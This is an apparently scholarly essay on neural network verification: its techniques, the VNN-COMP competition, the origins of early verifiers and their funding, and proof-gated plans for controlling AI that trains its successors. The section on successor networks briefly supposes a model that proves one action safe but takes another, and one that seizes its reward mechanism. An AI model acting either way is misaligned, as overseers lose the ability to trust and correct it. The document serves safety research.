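Planet had enclosed each ReLU in a triangle and used a linear solver on all the triangles together, which is slow for large networks. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter avoided the solver by using the dual of the linear problem, in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid bound. They could compute a good choice in one backward pass through the network, which was fast enough to use in training.

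CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published the same year, keeps the top edge of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges with a single line:

A ≥ αa, for any α between 0 and 1

Here a is the value that enters the ReLU, and A is the value that leaves it. The verifier starts from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs whose largest and smallest values over a box are easy to calculate. DeepPoly, a 2019 method from the ETH group, does almost the same calculation but comes from abstract interpretation.

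The lower limit depends on the choice of α. For f, if both ReLUs have a slope of 1, the lower limit is x − x = 0, which is exact. With slopes of 1 and 0, the limit is x, which can be as low as −1. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best limit.

Even with the best slopes, the lines treat each ReLU separately. An earlier section gave an example with two inputs:

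g = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, g is never more than 2, but the linear bound is 3. The only way to close this gap with linear bounds is to split.

### Mixed-integer programming, and branch-and-bound

Mixed-integer programming leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. Suppose a lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Each such ReLU gets a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

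A ≥ 0, A ≥ a, A ≤ uz, A ≤ a − l(1 − z)

The constraints force A to equal a when z = 1 and to be 0 when z = 0, so the encoding is exact. If z can be any number from 0 to 1, they allow exactly Planet's triangle. The solver starts with these triangles and fixes the z's to 0 or 1, one at a time, where necessary. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake showed in work published in 2019 that this is much faster when tight bounds l and u are computed first, because a ReLU that can't switch between on and off needs no z.

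Branch-and-bound does the same kind of search with any method of computing bounds. To prove that g is at most 2.5, it could go like this:

1. The bound for the whole problem is 3, which is too high, so split on the first ReLU.
2. If the first ReLU is off, only the second contributes, and the bound is 2. This branch is finished.
3. If the first ReLU is on, the bound is still 3, so split on the second.
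4. If the second is off, the bound is 2. If it is on, g equals 2x₁, which is also at most 2. The proof is complete.

Bound propagation can't directly use a condition such as "this ReLU is on", because it works with a box of inputs and the condition cuts through the box. β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier, β. For f in the branch where x ≥ 0, the lower line gives f(x) ≥ x, which guarantees only f(x) ≥ −1 over the full range from −1 to 1. But since x isn't negative in this branch, f(x) ≥ x − βx also holds for any β ≥ 0. With β = 1, the lower bound rises to 0.

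The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Each branch needs the same matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared these tools since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each tool gets networks, properties to verify and time limits, and runs on rented computers of equal cost. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports that Huan Zhang's team won in 2024 for the fourth year running. The team's tool, α,β-CROWN, won again in 2025 and 2026, for six wins in a row.

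The competition grew from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. Five of the 13 tools illustrate the results well.

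| Tool | Place | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85 percent as many violations as the winner but proved only 27 percent as many properties. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results for fewer problem sets, but it suggests that splitting matters much more for proving properties than for finding violations.

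Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck uses the same family of techniques as the winner. In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. Other tools are still useful, though. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, found that leading verifiers often solve different problems. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many problems that PeregriNN couldn't, and vice versa.

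The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but each query now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a property is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change. Another set includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces. A third set, ReluSplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more ReLUs that might switch, which makes the same property harder to prove.

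Progress from year to year is also hard to measure because the problems change, so the organisers want a fixed set. Much remains to be done even on networks trained to be easy to certify. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about small colour images within 1,000 seconds each. On the worst of the six, it failed on 14 percent.

### What became of the SMT line

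Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, came out in 2019. It handles more kinds of network than Reluplex and combines the solver with the kind of bound propagation described above. It isn't in the 2025 or 2026 rankings, though its team supplied one of the problem sets. In that set, a classifier has to recognise digits slanted to one side.

NeuralSAT carries on the SMT design in the competition. Like Reluplex, it uses contradictions to learn which combinations of choices to avoid, but it also uses abstraction to rule out branches. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when it might have come third without its wrong answers. So SMT-style search remains competitive, at least when combined with fast bounds.

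### When the verifier is wrong

As with Reluplex, a wrong proof can go unnoticed, because nobody knows whether a violation exists when no tool finds one. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers. For one set, Edoardo Manino generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and turned them into ReLU networks using a construction inspired by Reluplex's NP-completeness argument. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains violations hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

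The last column of the table mixes several kinds of failure. Agate, a new tool that came last in 2026, had 955 such results, and its developer blames many of them on a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports that a property holds if it finds none, a method its developer describes as unsound.

Rounding makes even counterexamples uncertain. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, more of the other tools' counterexamples counted against SobolBox, and its recorded wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. In 2026, they required a counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. If its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the organisers didn't count it as proof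 that another tool was wrong.

A more thorough remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Katz and colleagues had proposed in 2017. This is simple for linear constraints, because if they have no solution, you can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get a false statement. Suppose the goal is to prove that f never reaches 1.5. In the branch where the first ReLU is on, the constraints include f = x, x ≤ 1 and f ≥ 1.5, which together give 1.5 ≤ 1. The proof lists every split and, for each final branch, the numbers that produce the contradiction. Checking it takes only arithmetic and a test that the branches cover every case.

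Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz published a method for producing proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have published another. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a long-term goal, so for now a claim that a property holds depends on the tool's code being correct. Even a checked proof wouldn't account for rounding in the network's own arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say its bounds allow for rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

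### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks. They contain attention layers, which decide how much each piece of the input (a token) should influence the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names two obstacles. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, and it uses softmax, which turns a list of scores s₁, …, s_K into weights that add up to 1:

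weight of token j = exp(sⱼ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Every weight depends on every score, so limits for one score at a time lose a lot.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) removed part of this loss. Suppose a verifier knows a range for each token's score and wants the lowest possible weighted average of some fixed values, one for each token. They proved that the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. With 49 tokens, that leaves 2⁴⁹ combinations. But the lowest average comes from putting the scores of the lowest-valued tokens at the top of their ranges and all the others at the bottom. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so the verifier has just 50 cases to check.

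They tested this on small models that tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 16 tokens. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20 to 78 percent. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose only from 3 to 13 percent. In artificial attention problems with 32 or more tokens, the method certified nothing, though its bounds were still tighter than the comparison method's. The new calculation is exact only when the score ranges are independent, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that fully exact verifiers don't scale to attention of this kind.

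The competition's vision transformers are also tiny, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. The property to be verified is that changing the pixels of a small colour image by 1/255 of their range does not change the answer. Their designers also replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier.

Memory is another limit, because bound propagation stores large tables of coefficients and standard programs keep all of them on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread the tables over several processors, using methods developed for training large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

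The competition's language set, safeNLP, includes the task of recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The verifier has to prove that this small network gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains a sentence and some of its rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model itself, and a rewording that the task's designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. None of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text. According to Rezazadeh and Davoodi, work on full-size language models relies on statistics or on monitoring the model while it runs, so it gives a different kind of guarantee.

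### Two technical origins

The leading verifiers draw on at least two lines of work. Reluplex and Marabou come from SMT solving, while zonotopes, CROWN and the semidefinite bounds of Raghunathan and colleagues come from abstract interpretation and convex optimisation. Rudy Bunel and colleagues argued in 2018 that Reluplex and Planet can both be seen as forms of branch-and-bound, and the two lines of work have since moved closer together. Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, later co-wrote *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

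In 2017 the two lines of research were still largely separate, with different methods and mostly different researchers. A grant could therefore have helped one without affecting the other, and their origins have to be traced separately.

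## Where the neural network verifiers came from

The verifiers have three plausible origins. Research on self-modifying agents could have suggested the idea of proving properties of AI systems. FLI's grants on learning systems could have paid for the first tools. Or the tools could have grown out of older work on formal methods, aircraft and adversarial examples, with AI safety funders supporting only one branch.

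The table below sets out four kinds of evidence about the origins of four papers: their authors, citations, underlying techniques and funding acknowledgments. Three of the papers present early verifiers: Reluplex, the grid-based method in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), and Planet, from Rüdiger Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). The fourth is the later of the two 2018 papers on semidefinite certificates by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

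| Paper | Authors | Earlier work it cites | Technique it builds on | Funding it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Four computer scientists at Oxford | Pulina and Tacchella; research on adversarial examples | SMT solving | British research council grant on mobile autonomy |
| Katz and colleagues (Reluplex) | Five researchers at Stanford | Pulina and Tacchella; research on adversarial examples; Huang's team; the ACAS X proof by Platzer's group | SMT solving and the simplex method | Intel |
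| Ehlers (Planet) | One researcher at Bremen | Pulina and Tacchella; Huang's team; Reluplex | Logical (SAT) solving and linear programming | University of Bremen, with money from the German Excellence Initiative |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Three researchers at Stanford | Reluplex; Planet; Wong and Kolter; research on adversarial examples | Semidefinite programming | FLI and Open Philanthropy; two fellowships for Steinhardt |

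Of the four papers, only the one on semidefinite certificates acknowledges money from FLI. Its first version appeared some months after the three verifiers, which were all public by May 2017. Huang's, Katz's and Raghunathan's papers cite 102 works between them, none of which is a MIRI publication.

References and acknowledgements don't record a talk or conversation that made someone choose a topic, so they are better evidence that an influence existed than that none did. The authors' earlier work provides some of the missing evidence.

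### An SMT group with aircraft to certify

Much of Reluplex comes from its authors' earlier research. In 2006 Clark Barrett co-wrote a paper on "splitting on demand", a way for a specialised solver to hand its case splits to a general one. Reluplex does this when it splits on a ReLU. In 2014 Barrett, Tim King and Cesare Tinelli published a method for using linear and mixed-integer programming inside SMT solvers, and King wrote his doctoral thesis on solving problems of this kind. King, who was at Google by 2017, is one of three people Katz and colleagues thank for comments.

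Mykel Kochenderfer brought the aircraft problem to the team. He had published on collision avoidance since at least 2010, when he co-wrote a paper on modelling encounters between aircraft. In 2016 he and Kyle Julian, another Reluplex author, co-wrote the paper on compressing the collision avoidance table into a neural network. So two of the five authors had helped create the problem that Reluplex was meant to solve. The team calls proof that no input can cause an erroneous alert "paramount" for certifying the system. It also thanks Neal Suchy of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, and Lindsey Kuper of Intel, which paid for part of the work.

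These facts are enough to explain how Reluplex came about without crediting any AI safety program. People who knew how to build SMT solvers worked with people who had networks to certify, and a chip maker helped fund the work.

Katz's team cites a proof about ACAS X by the group of Platzer, an FLI grantee. The grant could not have contributed to the proof, because the group had finished it before Platzer applied to FLI. Katz's team borrowed no technique from the proof, and mentions it as something to combine with Reluplex in future.

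Researchers could have found Pulina and Tacchella's paper on verifying neural networks through FLI's 2015 agenda, which cited it, but the Computer Aided Verification conference was an easier way to find it. Pulina and Tacchella presented their paper there in 2010, and the Oxford and Stanford teams both presented their verifiers there in 2017. Others in the field were already interested by 2015, when Karsten Scheibler and colleagues presented similar work at a German workshop on verifying circuits and systems.

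### The problem of altered images

Reluplex's main test case came from aviation, but many later verifiers check local robustness, a property taken from research on adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such examples in 2013, and the Oxford and Stanford teams both cite the discovery in their introductions as a reason for wanting proofs.

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, connected the discovery to constraint solving. They noticed that researchers often trained a network to resist one attack and then tested it with the same attack. In their experiments, a network trained this way looked more robust against that attack, but not by their independent measure.

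They defined robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and summarised it over many images with two numbers. The adversarial frequency is the share of images that have an adversarial example within a chosen distance. The adversarial severity is the average distance from those images to their nearest adversarial examples, so a lower severity is worse. If 20 out of 100 images have an adversarial example within 20 grey levels, and the nearest ones are 8 levels away on average, the frequency is 20 percent and the severity is 8.

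The 2016 method searched only the region around the image where no ReLU switches, a limit that Reluplex later removed. Katz and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the robustness properties they tested and for observing that trying every combination of cases is infeasible in practice. This is the clearest case of a later verifier solving a problem that an earlier paper set.

Huang and colleagues were worried about self-driving cars. In one experiment, small changes to a picture of a stop sign made a network classify it as a speed limit of 30, with 79 percent confidence. They thanked Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who had each developed a well-known attack, and compared their verifier with both attacks on 500 images of digits. At the most generous settings, all three methods found adversarial examples for 97 to 99 percent of the images, and Papernot's attack needed the smallest changes.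 The verifier did much the same job as the attacks, but it could also search a whole grid of points and report if it found no adversarial examples.

Ehlers was less concerned with attackers. He studied one network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide and another that reads handwritten digits. For the second, he wanted to know whether a stain on the scanned paper could make the network mistake a certain 3 for a 4. Stains have soft edges, so he required the change to differ by at most 5 percent of full brightness between neighbouring pixels. He also kept the pixels near the border fixed. Planet took nine minutes to prove that no such stain causes this mistake.

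The three teams knew of each other's work. Ehlers chose Gurobi and Yices for his comparison because they had done best against Reluplex, and the Oxford team added a comment on Reluplex to a revised version of its paper. The Oxford team doubted that a method tested on 300 ReLUs would scale to its own digit network, which by its count had 630,016. But each team had its own method and its own funding, so a single program probably wasn't behind all three.

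### FLI's money at Stanford

Most of the links to FLI run through Stanford, where Aiken, Liang and the whole Reluplex team worked. The closest link is David Dill, who co-wrote both Reluplex and Certigrad, the system for training models with verified code. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge "Future of Life Institute grant 2016-158712" for Certigrad but don't say who held it. It may have been Aiken, because he had proposed writing machine learning code together with proofs that it is correct, or Liang, because he co-wrote Certigrad and two other papers that FLI helped to fund, the one on poisoned data and the later one on semidefinite certificates.

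Certigrad can't have been the source of Reluplex, regardless of who held the grant. Reluplex was public in February 2017, and Certigrad appeared at a conference in Sydney later that year. Certigrad also verifies training code, while Reluplex verifies a finished network. Dill worked on both, which shows that he was interested in two kinds of verification, but not that one project led to the other.

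The two kinds share a background in formal methods. Certigrad's developers thank Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant they used. He also co-wrote a 2006 paper on linear arithmetic in SMT solvers that Ehlers cites. Such links are to be expected between people who build proof tools, and they would exist even if FLI had never made a grant.

Aiken has his own link to the verifiers through his doctoral student Osbert Bastani, who was the first author of a paper on which Reluplex built. However, Aiken isn't one of the paper's six authors, three of whom worked at Microsoft Research, and his FLI proposal doesn't mention adversarial examples. He may have influenced the paper through his general interest in program analysis, but that interest didn't depend on the grant.

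FLI has a much better claim to credit for the certificates. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang state that FLI and Open Philanthropy partially supported the later 2018 paper. Steinhardt also had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation.

Open Philanthropy was probably the larger of the two safety funders by then. In April 2017 it reviewed the FLI grants, including the small budgets described earlier. From that year it also supported Liang's research at Stanford with $1,337,600, more than five times the $255,160 that FLI had recommended for him. The paper has no breakdown of how much came from each funder. FLI's grant might have helped Liang get the larger one, since Open Philanthropy had read the first-round applications and helped pay for the program. Open Philanthropy might equally have found him without FLI, as he was already working on machine learning at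 a leading university.

An acknowledgement shows that a funder's money supported the people who did the work. To show that the grant affected what they worked on, one has to compare the proposal with the results. Liang's 2015 proposal was to choose a model's weights so that its loss stays small under the worst distribution in a family. Training a network against adversarial examples has the same structure:

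minimise over θ the average, over training images x, of the largest loss at any x′ within distance ε of x

Here the worst altered image replaces the worst distribution. The research on poisoned data follows the same pattern, since the attacker chooses the worst false examples. So the certificates look like a natural continuation of the project FLI funded, though the proposal doesn't mention them.

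The grant probably gave Liang's group time to pursue an approach that others were also considering, rather than the idea itself. Mathematicians call such problems robust optimisation and had studied them long before 2015. Bastani and colleagues already cite a paper that describes training against adversarial examples as robust optimisation.

### Whether reflection research played a part

Reflection research has one weak connection to an early verifier. Huang and colleagues at Oxford cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical safety problems in machine learning. Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were among its authors, and Christiano had earlier co-written the 2013 draft on reflection in probabilistic logic. But the Oxford team cites the 2016 paper only to say that people increasingly regard AI safety as important. They use no technique from the paper, which is not about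 agents that prove things about their successors.

The developers also described their predecessors at the time, in their papers' related-work sections. Katz and colleagues discuss Pulina and Tacchella, Bastani's team, Huang's team and the ACAS X proof. The Oxford team discusses earlier attempts to verify networks with constraints and the literature on attacks. Neither team mentions self-modifying agents there. Authors sometimes leave out an influence, but they have little reason to hide one that would make their work look more important.

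The two problems also differ mathematically, which is a further reason for doubt. The Löbian obstacle arises when a system has to trust the proofs of another system much like itself. An ACAS Xu network doesn't prove anything. A verifier treats the network as a list of equations, and no theorem about self-reference prevents it from checking them. Checking them is hard because there are so many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, a problem MIRI's work doesn't address.

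Katz's team suggested that the solver write out a proof for a separate program to check, as a guard against rounding errors. For this they refer to a 2016 paper on proofs from SMT solvers, which Katz and Barrett had co-written. Kumar and Fallenstein's agent also relies on checkable proofs, accepting a successor only if it comes with one, but such proofs were a standard idea in formal methods, and both groups could have taken the idea from that field.

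The same is true of Certigrad's resemblance to Kumar's project. Both use proof assistants to write software together with its proof. Selsam and colleagues trace these tools back to Michael Gordon's work in 1979 and also cite his later book on HOL, the logic that Kumar used. Both projects build on Gordon's work, so they could resemble each other without either having learned from the other.

FLI's open letter and the agenda behind it may still have made proofs about AI seem more worthwhile to study, even to researchers who never applied for a grant. But that would be an effect of the whole campaign for AI safety, and it would be odd to credit it to reflection research, a small part of the agenda. Self-driving cars and aircraft also gave the Oxford and Stanford teams more immediate reasons for their work.

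### What the safety grants changed

The third account therefore fits the evidence best. The first verifiers applied techniques from formal methods to problems from aviation and adversarial examples. Safety funders became involved when Liang's group began to work on certificates. It is harder to say how different the field would be without their involvement.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter appear to have independently developed another kind of certificate at almost the same time. Their first paper appeared in November 2017, shortly after the first version of the semidefinite paper. Raghunathan and her co-authors compared the two methods on networks of the same size, each trained with its own certificate, for changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel. Wong and Kolter's certificate guaranteed an error of at most 26 percent, and the semidefinite one at most 35 percent. Wong and Kolter's method also worked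 on deeper networks, and guaranteed an error of at most 5.7 percent for one with four layers. So even without the semidefinite work, researchers would have had certificates for trained networks by the end of 2017.

The two groups helped each other after they had published. Wong and Kolter supplied the network for the comparison, and the later semidefinite paper thanks them both. That paper also drew on formal methods work, citing Ehlers for the kind of linear bound it tries to improve on.

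Liang's group was also in contact with the Reluplex authors. Katz, Barrett and Dill had worked with Nicholas Carlini to find the exact nearest adversarial examples for ten images, on a network with only 72 nodes. They told Raghunathan and her co-authors that changes of up to 0.05 made the network misclassify six of the ten, including four that it got wrong without any change. The semidefinite method covered a larger network and every test image, but it gave only a limit on the error. Here the verifiers came first, and the safety-funded researchers compared their own method against them.

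Liang's group still contributed early work on training networks for certification, which has since become a field of research in its own right. Ehlers had written in May 2017 that he hoped people would develop verification tools together with networks that are easier to verify. Raghunathan and her co-authors did this within months, apparently without knowing about his paper, which their first paper doesn't cite. Wong and Kolter were training networks in this way at the same time.

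The tools that now lead the yearly competition derive more from Wong and Kolter's certificates, Planet and Reluplex than from semidefinite programming. Without the FLI grants, these tools would probably look much the same, but Certigrad, whose only acknowledged funder was FLI, and some of the early work on tighter certificates might not exist.

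## Applying both notions to a network that trains its successor

A neural network could design or train its own replacement by writing the training code, producing examples for the new network to learn from, or grading the new network's answers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should wait until it can be done safely. Such a network would combine the two ideas from 2015, since people would have to trust a successor that is itself a set of trained weights. But the methods developed for each idea rest on assumptions that don't hold in this case.

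### What the successor theorems assume

The 2013 argument for approving a successor assumes that the successor takes an action only if its theory proves the action safe. For a program built to check proofs, this follows from the code. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers, and none of those steps has to check a proof. A language model can write a correct proof that one action is safe and then take a different action. So for neural networks the argument fails at its first premise, before Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

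Reflection research also assumes a formally stated goal. Developers can compute the reward they use in training, but the network may learn to pursue something else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that learns from human feedback, which can earn a high reward either by doing what people want or by taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

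The 2025 tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues don't require proofs, but their agent has to know that its later self will follow the same decision procedure. The theorems also cover only modifications that fix a single future choice, but a training run changes nearly all of a network's weights at once, and the successor may have an entirely different design.

### What the verifiers assume

Neural network verifiers need fixed weights, a bounded range of inputs and a property expressed as simple constraints on the outputs, though they don't need a stated goal. A successor has no final weights until its training ends, so nobody can verify it before then. Its inputs may also be messages and documents of any kind.

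The property is even harder to specify. Whether a piece of training code is dangerous depends on what the resulting model later does in the world, which no inequality between the first network's outputs can express. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish relations between inputs and outputs from relations between inputs and outcomes, and note that the second kind requires a model of the world. Even with such a world model, complete verifiers couldn't check the property, because the networks that could train a successor are far larger than those they can handle.

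### When the weights change

A certificate is a theorem about particular numbers, and it can lapse after a very small update. The three-ReLU network from the first section never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.30) − 200·max(0, x − 0.31) + 100·max(0, x − 0.32)

If further training changes the −200 by 1 percent, to −198, then f(1) = 1.38. The old proof is still correct for the original function, but that function is no longer in use.

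A proof with some margin can still hold after an update. Changing the middle weight by δ changes the output by at most 0.69 × |δ|, because max(0, x − 0.31) is never more than 0.69 in this range. If the required limit is 1.5, the original network's maximum is 0.5 below it, so the limit holds for any change in that weight of up to about 0.72. For the change of 2, this method shows only that the output is at most 2.38, which doesn't prove that it stays within the limit, although the real maximum is still below 1.5.

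In that case a verifier has to redo only some of the work. The ReLUs still switch on at the same inputs, so it only needs to recompute the values at the five points from the first section. Shubham Ugare and colleagues applied this idea to larger networks in 2023. When their verifier checks a slightly altered network, it starts from the tree of splits from the old proof.

This kind of reuse depends on the two networks being similar. If the successor has different layers, its ReLUs don't correspond to the old ones, and the old splits don't help. The specification and the verification software can still carry over, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to make each new system easier to verify than the last. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

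A proof about the limits placed on a network stays valid longer than a proof about its weights. The train theorem covers every controller that obeys the braking rule, so an operator can replace the neural network repeatedly without changing the proof or the monitor. The main proposals for combining proof with advanced AI all use some version of this idea.

### Three plans for proof-based safety

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to take the neural network out of the deployed system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose the following steps:

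1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the finished system may do.
3. AI tools turn what the network has learned into ordinary code, and produce a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code that doesn't have a valid one.

They would therefore verify the code and the hardware that runs it. A network could design its successor by any method, but the successor would run only if it were code that came with a proof. This builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s for much simpler properties.

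Step 3 is doubtful because the code has to be simpler than the network, and nobody knows whether a language model's abilities have a simpler form. One can always write out a network's arithmetic as ordinary code, but this doesn't make it easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better at learning but not at carrying out what they have learned. They concede that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can convert all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers would consider that too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI system study the first one's weights.

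Dalrymple and colleagues do not prescribe how the AI system works, but they ask for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the train, these would be the equations of motion, the condition x ≤ e, and KeYmaera X. The verifier can check the whole system beforehand or each output before it takes effect.

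Their definition of a guarantee includes more than formal proof. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and count the top three levels as strong. Level 8 is testing with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour remains uncovered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure.

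The paper has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Stuart Russell from the 2015 agenda, Clark Barrett from the Reluplex team, and Christian Szegedy, who drew attention to adversarial examples. None of them wrote the MIRI papers on the Löbian obstacle. The plan therefore reconnects neural network verification with the wider aims of the 2015 agenda, but not directly with reflection research.

Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder whose Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. The programme's original thesis was that such guarantees could make advanced AI useful in critical industries, and that success in those industries would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann revised this thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from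 training its own models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

The programme now aims to verify what AI agents produce, starting with secure software and then moving to hardware and control systems. One way to verify a neural network controller is to train a second network as a certificate. In the train example, the quantity x + v²/(2B) served as the certificate. People may not be able to find such a quantity by hand for a power grid, but an AI system can search for one and a small program can check it. These checks would not show that the agents themselves are safe. If a network trained its successor, these tools could help secure the computers it used to do so.

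### A checker that never changes

All three plans rely on a proof checker that is much simpler than the AI systems it restricts. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof library. They would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker".

This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no AI system has to approve its successor's reasoning. Suppose every action of every generation has to pass a checker that accepts proofs in a theory T. The principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" still matters, but the people who choose T rely on it, not the AI systems. People can believe that T is sound without proving it in T. Later generations use the same checker, so they don't need weaker and weaker theories. Ammann states the same assumption for ARIA's planned database of proofs, in which any theorem is certain to be true "modulo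 the proof checker and its axioms".

The obstacle returns if someone wants to prove in T that a system containing the checker will always be safe, because that proof would need the principle for every action the checker might accept. One solution is to prove the system safe in a stronger theory, which has to be done only once if the checker never changes. Another is to have the checker test a simple condition, as the train's monitor does. Ordinary mathematics shows that the braking inequality is sufficient for safety, so nobody has to reason about what T can prove.

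The 2013 problem also returns if an AI system may replace the checker and has to justify the new one. Tegmark and Omohundro describe rules for changing other rules, for instance by a vote. If people decide whether to replace the checker, they can again rely on their own judgement. So a fixed checker is a good way to manage without a solution to the problem, but the system can no longer rewrite every part of itself, and that freedom made the problem interesting.

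A gatekeeper can reject every program that comes without a proof of safety, including many that are safe, so it doesn't have to sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe ones. A different type of theorem, which shows that no procedure can do that sorting, therefore doesn't rule out such a checker, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. In a paper on a result of this type, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that ensuring a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely is mathematically impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to popular summaries that took the paper to rule out designing complex AI without unintended consequences.

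### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

The checker can establish only that a proof is valid. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that for the most serious AI threats, nobody has the world models, data or specifications that such a proof would need. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make its onboard software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would leave about 80 percent of it.

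Dickson's strongest example is biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, and he thinks that using verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

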